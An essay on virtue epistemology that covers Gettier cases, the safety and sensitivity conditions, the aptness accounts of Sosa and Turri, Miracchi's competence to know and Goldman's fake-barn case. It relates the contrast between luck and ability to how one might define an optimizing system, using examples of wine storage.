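# Competence and luck in theories of knowledge and in definitions of optimization

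## Lucky truths, ability and the question about optimization

Virtue epistemology is a family of theories of knowledge whose central claim is that a person knows something only if they reached the truth through ability. Someone who guesses the winner of a horse race may have a true belief about who will win, but they don't know it, because the belief did not come from skill. Philosophers developed this idea after simpler definitions of knowledge repeatedly included lucky true beliefs.

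The theory of agency studies what it takes for a thing to pursue goals. Some of its researchers face a related problem in trying to define optimization, which is roughly what a system does when it steers towards certain outcomes. Many systems reach orderly or useful states, some by accident. A definition that counted every good outcome as optimization would therefore be too broad to be useful, as would a definition of knowledge that counted every true belief. Epistemologists have invented many short cases to distinguish luck from ability, and one can adapt many of them by replacing the believer with a system.

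### Justified true belief and the hidden sheep

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is so, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. To analyse it is to find conditions that are each necessary for it and that together suffice. On the best-known proposal, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. S is justified in believing P.

Justification here means something like adequate support from evidence, and it is required so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. If William is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right without knowing. Philosophers often call the definition of knowledge as justified true belief the traditional definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), this label exaggerates how traditional the definition is, since the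 people who spelled it out in the twentieth century were mostly attacking it.

The lasting objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief came from *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963). It assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification passes from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. A person can therefore deduce a truth from a false but justified belief. The deduced belief is justified and true, but its truth has nothing to do with the evidence for it.

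Forbidding reasoning from falsehoods is an obvious repair that does not go far enough, as a case that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. In the version in Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), a man called Roddy looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. The object he sees is only sheep-shaped (other tellings use a big hairy dog, or a dog in disguise), but a real sheep is hidden behind it. Roddy's belief is true, his eyesight is good and he has no reason for suspicion. Yet almost no epistemologist would say that he knows there is a sheep in the field, and he has arguably inferred nothing from a false premise, since he simply looked and believed.

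The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Linda Zagzebski with a recipe for such cases. The first step is to take a belief that is justified but false, as when Roddy looks at the sheep-shaped object and the field has no sheep in it. The second is to change the surroundings so that the belief comes out true by luck, here by putting a sheep behind the object. The recipe works against any further condition added to the three, so long as a false belief could also meet that condition. Many later philosophers therefore stopped adding separate conditions and tried to describe the connection between the believer and the truth. The pattern is far older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who takes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds real water there under a rock.

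### Two demands on knowledge

There are two ways to explain what went wrong for Roddy. One is that he was right by luck, and the other is that his eyesight was not what made him right. The two diagnoses sound alike, and Pritchard observes that introductions to the subject tend to treat them as one. They are easy to confuse because the natural way to stop a success from being lucky is to have ability produce it, and a success produced by ability looks safe from luck.

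Pritchard argues that the anti-luck demand and the ability demand on knowledge are distinct. The anti-luck demand is that the believer's success in believing truly must not be a matter of luck. The ability demand is that this success must be the product of the believer's own cognitive ability. His theory, anti-luck virtue epistemology, has a separate condition for each demand.

Roddy's case cannot settle whether he is right about this, because it can be read as a failure on both counts. Roddy's belief could easily have been false, and an animal he has not seen best explains why it is true. But whether he fails the ability demand depends on what "product of" means. He passes if it is enough that an ability produced the belief and that the belief is true, and fails only if the ability has to explain why the belief is true.

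The word "luck" needs narrowing too. Suppose a woman wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it. She was lucky to get the book, and in that sense lucky to have the true beliefs, but nobody would deny that she knows what she learned. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, separates luck in having good evidence, which is compatible with knowledge, from luck in being right given the way one formed the belief, which rules knowledge out.

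### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers turn the ban on luck into a usable condition by asking what would have happened if things had been different. They describe these alternatives as possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if little about the actual situation would have to change to reach it.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires *sensitivity*, meaning that S would not believe P if P were false. In symbols this is ¬P □→ ¬B(P), where ¬ means "not", B(P) means that S believes P, and □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Roddy's belief is not sensitive, because if the sheep had wandered into the next field, he would still have looked at the same object and believed the same thing.

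Ernest Sosa instead proposed *safety*, the condition that if S were to believe P, P would be true (B(P) □→ P). This means that S's belief could not easily have been false. Roddy's belief fails this condition too, since a sheep can easily wander off.

The two formulas are contrapositives of each other, so they would be equivalent if they used the plain "if … then" of logic. But they are statements about what would have happened, and such statements are not always equivalent to their contrapositives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* borrows an example from David Lewis, in which Boris stayed away from a party because Olga was going. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have stayed at home too, because he would gladly have gone without her there.

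To test whether a belief is sensitive, we check the nearest world in which P is false, however remote, whereas to test whether it is safe, we check only nearby worlds in which S holds the belief. In Sosa's example, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. He would have believed the same if the bag had stuck on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. But if the chute is in good order, the bag could not easily have stuck, so the belief is safe, and most people would say that he knows. In Pritchard's variation, the chute has a snag that the bag only just missed. The belief is then unsafe, and it no longer seems to be knowledge.

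A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to give the correct reading, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But it is not safe, because in another close world she reads the thermometer and believes a wrong reading.

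Sosa's formula, B(P) □→ P, needs adjusting because on Lewis's account of such conditionals the actual world is the closest world to itself, so every true belief would satisfy the formula automatically. Safety theorists therefore read the condition as requiring P to be true in all nearby worlds where S believes P. They disagree about how strict to be. Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no false belief in any close world, whereas Pritchard allows a few in worlds that are close but not very close. There is also no agreed measure of closeness. Williamson accepts that one may have to decide whether somebody knows before one can decide whether the belief was safe. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define knowledge, which Williamson does not.

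### A losing ticket and a broken calculator

Closeness is different from probability, as a lottery example shows. Lottie holds one ticket in a fair lottery, and the odds against it are ten million to one. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she correctly concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. Most philosophers deny that she knows this. Yet she would have known it if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, even one that gets one result in a hundred thousand wrong. Such a newspaper is about a hundred times more likely to mislead her than her reasoning from the odds.

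Safety theorists explain this by the size of the change that error would require. For Lottie's ticket to win, only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently. Pritchard thinks this also explains why people buy lottery tickets but do not bet, at similar odds, on North Korea winning the football World Cup. Psychology experiments give him some support, since people rate a close event as riskier than a distant one even when they know the two are equally probable.

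Williamson gives a different argument for distinguishing safety from low probability. A man who is safe from each gunman is safe from all of them, but a low risk from each gunman adds up to a high risk if there are enough of them.

The explanation is incomplete. A typesetter's slip also looks like a small change, and it takes some argument to show that it is a more distant possibility than the lottery balls falling differently. Pritchard assumes that a properly reliable newspaper leaves no close possibility of error. He may be right, but the judgement about closeness here seems to depend on the judgement about knowledge. Even if the explanation fails, a very low chance of error is still not enough for knowledge.

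Arithmetic raises a different difficulty. In another of Pritchard's cases, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator and believes its answer, 156. The calculator is broken and gives random answers. Mathema clearly does not know that 12 × 13 is 156. But this is a necessary truth, so the belief is true in every possible world. If safety concerned only the proposition that Mathema believes, this lucky belief would count as safe.

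The remedy is to judge a belief's safety by how the believer formed it. We hold the method fixed, here copying this calculator's display, and ask what beliefs it would have produced in similar circumstances. It would have produced beliefs that the answer is 149, 203 or some other number, nearly all of them false. This remedy was somewhat ad hoc at first, but Pritchard later gave it a better justification by shifting from luck to risk. On this later view, a knower could not easily have reached a false belief on the same basis, whatever the belief is about. Merely failing to form a belief does not count as error. A woman who remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings still knows it, even if on another day she might have been too diffident to trust her memory.

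This leaves the question of how to describe the method. Mathema's method can be correctly described as "using a calculator", which is a reliable way to do sums, or as "using this broken calculator", which is an unreliable one. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for any definition of success that depends on what would have happened in similar cases, whether the definition is applied to a believer or a machine.

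### From believers to systems

An ability is a kind of disposition. A disposition is a fact about what a thing would do in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard, and people keep their abilities while they sleep. *Reliability* is a tendency to succeed in a high proportion of cases across some range of circumstances. Pritchard requires any cognitive ability to be reliable and to fit with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. A generally reliable ability can still produce a success that is not safe, as in the case of Roddy, who has excellent eyes.

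Two more terms come from the study of physical and computational systems. A system's *state space* is the set of all the conditions it could be in. For a heated room, this might be every combination of a temperature with the heater being on or off. A *trajectory* is the system's path through that space over time, such as the room cooling overnight and warming after the heater comes on at six. With these terms, we can ask about a system what safety theorists ask about a belief. Would the system still have reached this state if it had started slightly differently or been disturbed along the way?

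Suppose three places to keep wine are all at 12°C, the temperature the owner wants. One is a garden shed that happens to pass through 12°C on a mild April morning. Another is a deep cellar surrounded by rock that stays at 12°C all year. If somebody leaves the cellar door open in July, the cellar returns to 12°C after the door is shut. The third is a cabinet that measures its own temperature and switches a compressor on or off to correct it. The shed reached 12°C once, by accident, while the cellar and the cabinet reach it dependably. The cabinet also has a mechanism that seems to explain its success, much as good eyesight explains an ordinary sighting of a sheep.

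Nobody wants to say that the shed optimizes, but opinions may differ about the cellar. Alex Flint, a researcher in the theory of agency, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of states from many starting points and despite disturbances. Definitions of this kind don't explicitly mention competence. Perhaps they don't need to, if a system's competence is just dependable success across enough varied conditions. Or the cellar and the cabinet may differ in a way that a definition of optimization ought to capture. Does such a definition pick out success that was no accident, or success that the system achieved through its own competence?

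## An archer's shot in the wind, and Sosa's account of competence

Ernest Sosa proposed the safety condition, but he is best known for a theory that explains knowledge in terms of competence. In *Sosa's virtue epistemology*, Kvanvig calls him the father of modern virtue epistemology, an approach Sosa first suggested in a 1980 paper. Its best-known form is in his book *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), which compares believing something to shooting an arrow.

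### Accurate, adroit and apt

Suppose a skilled archer shoots well at a target. In ordinary conditions the arrow would hit, but a gust of wind blows it off course. Then another gust happens to blow it back, and it hits after all. Sosa assesses a shot in three respects:

- It is *accurate* if it achieves its aim, which here is to hit the target.
- It is *adroit* if the archer shot with competence.
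- It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.

This shot is accurate, since it hit the target, and adroit, since the archer shot well. But it is not apt, because her skill is not why it hit the target.

Sosa thinks we can judge anything a person does with an aim in the same way. The aim of belief is truth, so a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person formed it competently, and apt if it is true because the person formed it competently. On this theory, knowledge is apt belief. Sosa calls this animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge, which is roughly knowing that one knows, requires more. Pritchard finds the idea compelling, since success seems to gain a special value when it comes from ability.

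| Shot | Accurate | Adroit | Apt | A similar belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner shoots wildly and hits | yes | no | no | A lucky guess about the winner of a horse race |
| A gust blows a skilled shot wide | no | yes | no | Roddy's belief, if the field had no sheep in it |
| One gust blows a skilled shot off course and another blows it back | yes | yes | no | Roddy's belief, with a sheep behind the object |
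| A skilled shot hits in still air | yes | yes | yes | An ordinary sighting of a sheep |

Roddy's case closely resembles that of the two gusts, since the sheep-shaped object misled him and the hidden sheep made his belief true anyway. Both he and the archer have *intervening luck*, which comes between the use of an ability and the success. If aptness rules out such luck by itself, a theory of knowledge may not need a separate anti-luck condition. Strong virtue epistemology is the view that it needs none, because knowledge is simply true belief held because of ability.

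An apt performance can still depend on some kinds of luck. An archer may hit the target through skill on a day when the wind just happens not to blow. Her shot is apt even though it could easily have missed. Sosa says much the same about a man who recognises the one real barn in a district full of fakes.

### Seat, shape and situation

Hirvelä's *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* quotes Sosa's 2007 definition of a competence, which is roughly a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success highly likely in suitable conditions. How likely success must be depends on the task. A baseball player may be competent at hitting fastballs and still miss more than half of them, but eyesight that misled someone half the time would not be a competence.

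A person's actual record does not settle whether they are competent. A very unlucky archer might be highly competent and never hit anything. Someone with no talent for pool might pocket all the striped balls with a single shot. A person can even succeed at something nobody could be competent at, such as rolling six sixes in a row with a fair die.

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts, as Gómez Alonso explains in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (2021). The *seat* is the agent's underlying skill, the *shape* is her present condition, and the *situation* is her surroundings. Sosa's example is driving. According to a review of his book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the seat of a driver's competence is in her brain, nervous system and body. A good driver keeps this skill while asleep, but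 to drive well she must also be in the right shape, which means awake and sober, and in the right situation, such as on a road free of ice.

With this division, we can say without contradiction that a drunk woman is a good driver but can't drive well tonight. She has the seat of the competence but not the shape. If she is sober and skids on black ice, she lacks only the right situation.

An archer can be competent even though she would miss in a hurricane, since no competence works everywhere. Some range of shapes and situations therefore has to count as suitable. In a sport, the rules and the players' interests largely determine that range, but it is less clear what determines it for eyesight. Anyone defining optimization must similarly choose which disturbances a system has to withstand.

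A person can also deserve credit for succeeding in bad conditions. In *Manifest Failure* (2011), John Turri points out that Tiger Woods won the US Open with a damaged knee and a fractured leg. His shape was far from normal, but the victory still showed his skill, perhaps more than a win in full health would have.

Sosa's division of competence into seat, shape and situation may be enough to explain the case of the archer and the two gusts. On a gusty day she is in a poor situation, so she lacks the complete competence, and her hit cannot have come from it. But luck can also intervene when an agent has all three in order.

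### Why "because" is too weak

A shot is apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. The natural reading is that the archer's competence must be among the causes of her success. But her competence is among the causes even in the wind. The two gusts roughly cancelled each other out, so if she had aimed at a tree, they would have left the arrow on course for the tree. Her skilful aim helped to cause the hit, and the shot still was not apt. (John Greco asks for more than a cause, namely that ability be the most important part of the explanation of the success.)

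Sosa tries to exclude such cases by distinguishing why a belief exists from why it is true. Roddy's eyesight helps explain why he believes there is a sheep in the field, but it does not follow that his eyesight helps explain, even slightly, why that belief is true. Turri agrees that something can explain why a belief exists without explaining why it is true. He compares this to a carpenter's skill, which may explain why a house exists but not why it is now abandoned.

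Turri then describes a case in which competence does explain why the belief is true. Holmes has worked out that a Dr Hubble poisoned a woman while pretending to treat her. The crime scene is misleading, and a competent but less than masterly inspection would suggest that the murderer has a limp. Watson is making such an inspection, measuring the distance between footprints and comparing their depth. Holmes does not want to discourage him and, because Watson is working so competently, decides to make sure he is right. Holmes disguises himself as a porter, crosses the street and kicks Hubble so hard that the doctor limps from then on. Watson then concludes that the murderer has a limp.

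Watson's belief is true because of his competence, which moved Holmes to make it true. But Watson does not know that the murderer has a limp. No fault in his seat, shape or situation explains this, since he had the skill, was fit to use it, and used it in a normal setting for detective work.

Philosophers of action had already met this problem. Donald Davidson held that a person acts intentionally when a belief and a desire give the person a reason for the action and also cause it. In 1973 he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. His belief and desire gave him a reason to do this and caused him to do it, but he did not do it intentionally.

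This is a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right cause produces the right effect by the wrong route. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, the climber jiggles the rope instead, and the supplement compares his movement to the effect of a muscle twitch or a gust of wind. Davidson was sceptical that anyone could specify the right route.

An archer's hit can be apt even when something outside her helps. Every arrow depends on air and gravity, and an archer who allows for a steady crosswind relies on it to bring her arrow onto the target. A rule against all outside help would therefore be too strict. It would also fail to rule out the climber's case, because nothing outside him intervened between his thought and the loosening of his grip.

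### Turri's use of manifestation

Turri's solution is to replace "because" with *manifestation*, the relation between a disposition and an outcome that displays it. In one of his examples, a baby knocks over a glass of orange juice, and the glass falls and breaks. Its breaking manifests its fragility. In another, a dinner guest knocks a glass carafe off the table, and Turri catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe stays whole because it is fragile, since otherwise he might not have bothered to catch it, but its staying whole does not manifest its fragility.

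The difference remains even when fragility brings about breaking, a more usual result than staying whole. Suppose that a man who hates delicate glassware sees a wine glass fall and destroys it in mid-air with an explosive that would have destroyed an iron pot. The glass breaks because it is fragile, since he would have spared anything sturdier, but its breaking does not manifest its fragility.

Turri makes the same point with a microwave oven. Normally the oven's radiation heats a cup of water until it boils. But suppose the radiation sets fire to a badly insulated wire, and the fire shuts off the radiation, spreads to the cup and boils the water. Pressing the start button led to the water boiling, but the oven did not boil it. As in Roddy's case, bad luck stopped the normal process and good luck produced the normal result anyway.

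By Turri's definition, you know Q if and only if your truly believing Q manifests your cognitive competence. The archer exercises her competence whenever she shoots well, but a hit manifests it only if it comes about in the right way. Watson likewise exercised his competence, but the truth of his belief did not manifest it.

Turri calls such beliefs "adept" and reserves "apt" for Sosa's original formula. In 2007 Sosa mentioned manifestation as a promising alternative but did not pursue it. He has since adopted it. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, he calls an attempt apt if and only if its success manifests the agent's relevant competence. Philosophers now mostly discuss aptness in this sense.

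The new definition also handles a case that is a problem for the view that knowledge can't come from reasoning from a falsehood. Hans brings 100 copies of his handout to a talk, counts 53 people and concludes that he has enough. There are actually 52, because one man changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Hans has reasoned from a falsehood, but surely he knows that he has enough copies. Turri can say that Hans's true conclusion manifests his competence, because he counted carefully and an error of one hardly matters when he has nearly fifty copies to spare.

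Hetherington (2012) objects that Turri has not met Gettier's challenge. Gettier raised a problem for conceptions of knowledge that allow a person's justification to fall short of guaranteeing the truth. But a false belief cannot be a case of truth manifesting competence, so Hetherington thinks Turri has adopted an infallible standard.

That description seems correct, but it is hard to see how a solution could avoid fitting it, because Zagzebski's recipe produces counterexamples to any condition that a false belief can meet. On Turri's view the competence is still fallible, and people with good eyesight can misjudge what they see.

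### Miracchi's competence to know

Lisa Miracchi thinks Sosa and Turri have chosen the wrong competence. They hold that knowledge requires a competence to believe truly, but she argues that no general relation between exercising that competence and believing truly amounts to knowledge. Hirvelä recounts two of her examples.

In one case, a person mistakes a sheepdog for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, and this is no coincidence, because the dog would not be there without a sheep. In the other, a woman tries to deceive a man, but somebody has lied to her about the same matter, so what she tells him is true and he believes it. Where such things happen systematically, competent people could keep reaching the truth without gaining knowledge.

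*Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem* (Miracchi 2015) holds that the relevant competence is a competence to know. When all goes well, exercising it simply is knowing, which Miracchi calls a manifestation. When something goes wrong, the person has performed competently but does not know, and she calls this a *degenerate exercise*. The belief may be false, or true by luck, as Roddy's was.

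Miracchi treats knowledge as the basic case of exercising a competence, rather than as one possible result of a neutral event like the release of an arrow. On her view, a degenerate exercise counts as an exercise only because its conditions depart from those in which the person would have known. She therefore does not need a further relation to join a competent belief to its truth.

Miracchi's account is circular as a definition, because it explains knowledge by a competence to know. She accepts the circularity and does not consider it vicious, because she is not trying to define knowledge in more basic terms. But the account is little help in deciding whether a disputed belief is knowledge.

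Hirvelä argues that Sosa can still handle both examples. Sosa requires perceptual knowledge to rest on an apt perceptual experience, and seeing a dog as a sheep is not apt. For knowledge from testimony, he requires both the speaker and the hearer to be competent, and a woman who is trying to deceive is not testifying competently. These replies seem to work, but they make Sosa's account somewhat more complicated, because each source of knowledge now needs its own condition.

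Hirvelä also doubts that knowledge requires a competence to know. A woman might work through a very long and difficult deduction from premises she knows. Most of the time she would slip somewhere, but today she follows the rules of logic at every step and reaches a true conclusion. It is natural to say that she knows it, although she isn't reliable at deductions like this one. If she does know it, the example looks like a problem for Sosa too, since she is no more reliable at reaching true conclusions than at reaching knowledge. Sosa and Miracchi could both reply that she doesn't know it, because she could so easily have gone wrong.

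For Miracchi, a belief is justified if it is an exercise of a competence to know, and a competence must make knowledge likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* describes a person who learned to recognise beech trees at home and has unwittingly arrived somewhere with only elms, which look just like beeches to an untrained eye. Her belief that there is a beech nearby is false but seems justified. In Sosa's terms, she still has the seat and shape of her competence but is in the wrong situation, so her ability no longer meets Miracchi's requirement that it make knowledge likely. Christoph Kelp counts her belief as justified because he requires only that a belief come from an ability to know, whether or not the ability works well where she is.

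### Manifestation as a primitive

Turri acknowledges that he treats manifestation as *primitive*, relying on our ordinary grasp of it instead of defining it. Zagzebski had earlier proposed that a person who knows believes the truth "because of" intellectual virtue. Some critics, including Pritchard, found this obscure, and she admitted that she had no account of the relation. Turri thinks that manifestation supplies what she needed, but critics may object that he has also named the right relation without explaining it.

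Sosa replies in *Judgment and Agency* that a theory may take manifestation as primitive. This has merit, since definitions have to stop somewhere and we can recognise manifestation in glasses and ovens, where knowledge is not at issue. Sosa also applies the idea to action and perception, as Hazlett discusses in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*. Davidson's climber fits the same pattern, since the loosening of his grip fulfils his desire without manifesting any competence at carrying out his intentions.

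This answers someone who demands a definition of every term, but it helps less when people disagree about a case. Someone unsure whether the truth of a belief manifests competence may be able to decide only by judging whether the believer knows. The safety condition has the same weakness when people disagree about which possibilities are close.

A machine at least has a mechanism that can be inspected. Suppose a wine cabinet set to 12°C gets too warm and switches on its compressor, but the compressor jams. A cold draught then happens to bring the cabinet back to 12°C. An engineer who traced the causes would say that the draught cooled the wine and the cabinet did not. She could not have learned this from the temperature record alone, because it might look the same when the compressor works.

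## A real barn among fake ones, and competence that could easily have failed

The draught that cooled the wine after the compressor jammed was intervening luck, because it did what the cabinet had failed to do. In another kind of luck, an ability works as it should and produces a success, but it would have failed on almost any similar occasion nearby. Philosophers usually discuss this kind through a story about a man looking at a barn.

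### Henry and the façades

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son, including a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view, and there is little traffic to distract him. Most of us would say he knows it is a barn.

But suppose Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades, which have no back walls or interiors but look exactly like barns from the road. He has not come across any of them yet, and the object he is looking at is a real barn. If a façade had stood there instead, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman thinks that once we hear this, we will be strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows. (The example comes from Carl Ginet, according to Pritchard.)

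Roddy was looking at something that was not a sheep, but Henry is looking at a real barn and believes it is a barn because he sees it. Goldman had earlier proposed that a person knows a fact if the fact causes the belief in a suitable way. He admits that this proposal can't explain why Henry lacks knowledge, since the barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way.

Pritchard calls Henry's luck *environmental* because Henry is lucky only in where he is looking. Nothing comes between his eyesight and the truth of his belief in the way that the gusts came between the archer's skill and her hit.

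His belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at a different barn-shaped object in the district, and almost any other would have given him a false belief. His belief about the barn in front of him could perhaps not easily have been false, since that barn is a solid building that was probably never going to be a façade. But as with Mathema's broken calculator, safety also depends on what else he could easily have come to believe in the same way.

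Goldman's own explanation is that knowing something involves being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. He points to an old use of the verb, as when Hamlet says that he knows a hawk from a handsaw. Leaving out some refinements, he holds that a person S knows by looking that an object has a property F, such as being a barn, if and only if:

1. the object has F;
2. seeing the object gives S an experience that leads S to believe that it has F;
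3. there is no relevant alternative in which something without F would lead S to the same belief through an experience that is alike in every respect that matters to the belief.

Henry fails the third condition, because a façade would have looked the same to him.

Under the third condition, mistakes that S would make on the basis of a different appearance don't count. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. He still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf doesn't look like a dachshund and he would be relying on different features when he mistook it for a dog. A faulty ability can therefore still produce knowledge when the success doesn't depend on the fault.

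Whether Henry knows he is seeing a barn depends largely on which alternatives are relevant. Goldman points out that Henry could have been looking at a fake even in a district with no other façades, since somebody could have put up just one. The nearby façades only make that possibility relevant. Goldman leaves open whether it would still be relevant if all the façades were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single façade and now had none. He is attracted to the view that relevance depends partly on which alternatives the person talking about Henry has in mind, and not only on Henry's circumstances. If so, two people could disagree about whether Henry knows without either being mistaken about his situation.

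Goldman also applies his account to a door with an electric eye. We are tempted to say that the door "knows" something is coming, because it has a reliable mechanism for detecting whether something is there. Saying that the door has good reasons for thinking so would be much odder. The barn problem arises for the door too. If blowing litter set it off all day, we would be less tempted to say that it knew a customer was coming, even when one was.

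### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Henry's case is a problem for strong virtue epistemology, the view that knowledge is true belief held because of ability. His true belief seems to manifest his competence at recognising barns. If so, strong virtue epistemologists have to say that he knows.

Sosa accepts this. He says the same about a person who sees a red surface in good light, when a joker who controls both the surface and the lighting could just as easily have shown a white surface under red light. Carter observes in *Robust Virtue Epistemology as Anti-Luck Epistemology* that Sosa is the only defender of the view who accepts this. The others try to show that Henry's ability is not responsible for his success in the right way.

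To make his verdict easier to accept, Sosa adds that Henry has only animal knowledge, which is apt belief. He lacks reflective knowledge, which also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. To have that, Henry would need to judge competently that he is well placed to recognise a barn by looking, and he can't do so in this district. People who deny that Henry knows may be noticing that he lacks reflective knowledge.

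One problem with this explanation is that a small child in ordinary countryside may recognise a barn without having any opinion about how well placed she is to do so. Like Henry, she would then have animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. But someone who denies that Henry knows will probably still say that the child does. Sosa could reply that even a child has some implicit trust in her eyesight, and that this trust is well placed in her case but not in Henry's. He would then be relying on the difference between their surroundings to explain why one knows more than the other, as his critics wanted him to.

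In *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), Sosa adds that a performer may take some background conditions for granted. These conditions have to hold, but the performer need not check them, and they may hold only by luck. A baseball player making a catch in a night game, for example, can take it for granted that the floodlights will stay on. She deserves credit for the catch even if the wiring was about to fail.

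This idea seems right about the catch, but it is harder to apply to Henry because we can describe the background condition in two ways. The condition holds if he takes for granted that this object is not a façade, but fails if he takes for granted that there are no façades nearby. What a performer may take for granted also depends on the task. A film scout whose job is to tell real buildings from scenery could not assume that whatever looks like a barn is one.

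### Whether Henry has the ability in that district

Strong virtue epistemologists can also reply that Henry lacks the relevant ability while he is among the façades. He can recognise barns at home, but in this district he would need the ability to tell barns from façades, and he doesn't have it. His true belief would then not be a success through ability, so they could agree that he does not know.

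Pritchard has two replies. The first is that we do judge abilities relative to surroundings, but usually only roughly. Nobody would test a pianist by asking her to play under water. But a pianist who plays outdoors on a sunny day uses the same ability as she does indoors, even though there is more noise. We don't normally credit people with a separate ability for every small change in their surroundings.

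His second reply is that whether a person shows an ability depends on where she is, not on where she could easily have been. Suppose the pianist is playing in a room surrounded by water, and the walls could give way at any moment. She could very easily have been under water, but she isn't, and she is showing her ordinary ability to play. Henry could very easily have been looking at a façade, but he is looking at a barn, so he too is showing his ordinary ability.

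The pianist's room is dry, while Henry's district really is full of façades, so one might object that the two cases are not alike. A closer comparison would be a pianist in a hotel where every piano but one has broken keys. She happens to sit down at the good one and plays beautifully. It seems clear that she too plays well through her ordinary ability, so Pritchard's argument still holds.

A better objection is that recognising, unlike playing the piano, involves telling one thing from another, so it may depend more on what else is around. A man may be able to pick out his suitcase at an airport, but not after a conference that gave everyone the same suitcase. He then seems unable to recognise his suitcase, even if the first one he picks up happens to be his. This fits Goldman's account of knowledge as telling things apart. Pritchard has shown that someone can have an ability to perform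 even when they could easily have failed, but it is less clear that this holds for every ability to recognise.

We face a similar choice when assessing machines. Suppose a wine cabinet in a kitchen stays at 12°C all year, but its plug is so loose that a passing cat could easily have knocked it out. The cabinet kept the wine cool through its own operation, but it could easily have failed. Whether the loose plug counts against the cabinet depends on whether we are assessing the cabinet alone or as installed in that kitchen.

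### Attempts to get safety from ability

Pritchard concludes that ability does not guarantee safety, so he requires both for knowledge. Strong virtue epistemologists who agree with him about Henry have to show that the right kind of success through ability is always safe. Carter explains that this is difficult because the relation between a person's true belief and her ability is a matter of what actually happened, while safety depends on what would have happened in similar cases. It is not obvious how the first could guarantee the second.

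Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese avoid this difficulty in *Modal Virtue Epistemology* by defining competence in terms of success across close cases under normal conditions. Of the accounts discussed so far, theirs is the most like Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which also depends on what happens across a range of conditions. But under a definition of this form, whether Henry knows depends on which conditions are normal. He passes the test if a district full of façades is abnormal, because we then leave out the cases in which he is fooled, but he fails if normal conditions can include whatever happens to be around him.

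Turri first defined knowledge as truth manifesting competence. In a later paper, he proposed that the *safety* of a belief, and not just its truth, must manifest the believer's competence. This guarantees that all knowledge is safe, but Carter objects that it rules out too much. Suppose Henry comes to a fork and could easily have taken the road to the façades, but on a whim he takes the other one. He sees a barn in ordinary countryside and surely knows that it is one. His belief is safe because he is in a good place for recognising barns, but he is there because of a whim and not his eyesight, so the belief's safety doesn't manifest his competence. Most ordinary visual knowledge would fail Turri's test for the same reason.

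Carter's example is also awkward for the safety condition. If Henry could easily have taken the other road, it isn't clear why the mistakes he would have made there are too remote to count. Carter assumes they are, which seems right. But a façade half a mile down the road Henry took would apparently count against him, while one the same distance down the other road would not.

Carter's own proposal is that success can depend on ability and luck to different degrees. Phil, a keen golfer, can easily tell a five-iron from a nine-iron at 10 feet. At 200 feet he can only guess, and he guesses right. If we move him back from the clubs one foot at a time, his being right depends a little more on luck at each step. Carter therefore rejects Greco's assumption that a success due to ability is never due to luck. He holds that a person knows when being right depends more on ability than on luck, and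 he argues as follows that such beliefs are safe:

1. If a belief is correct because of ability, in the sense that knowledge requires, its correctness depends more on ability than on luck.
2. Its correctness depends more on ability than on luck if and only if worlds in which the abilities used could not easily have led to error are closer than worlds in which they do lead to error.
3. A belief that meets this condition about worlds is safe enough for knowledge.

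Henry fails the condition in step 2, because worlds in which his eyesight misleads him are very close. So does an archer in one of Pritchard's examples, who happens to choose the only target not protected by an invisible force field.

The weak point is step 2. It replaces a comparison between the contributions of ability and luck with a condition about nearby errors, which is so similar to safety that it is not surprising that safety follows. The condition also seems too easy to meet. If somebody secretly arranged a man's surroundings so that he could never go wrong, the man would meet the condition even if his abilities contributed nothing. Carter says that such a man would lack knowledge because his success does not depend on his abilities, but step 2 doesn't imply this. *No Safe Haven for the Virtuous*, an article in *Episteme*, objects that arguments from ability to safety establish the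 wrong kind of safety.

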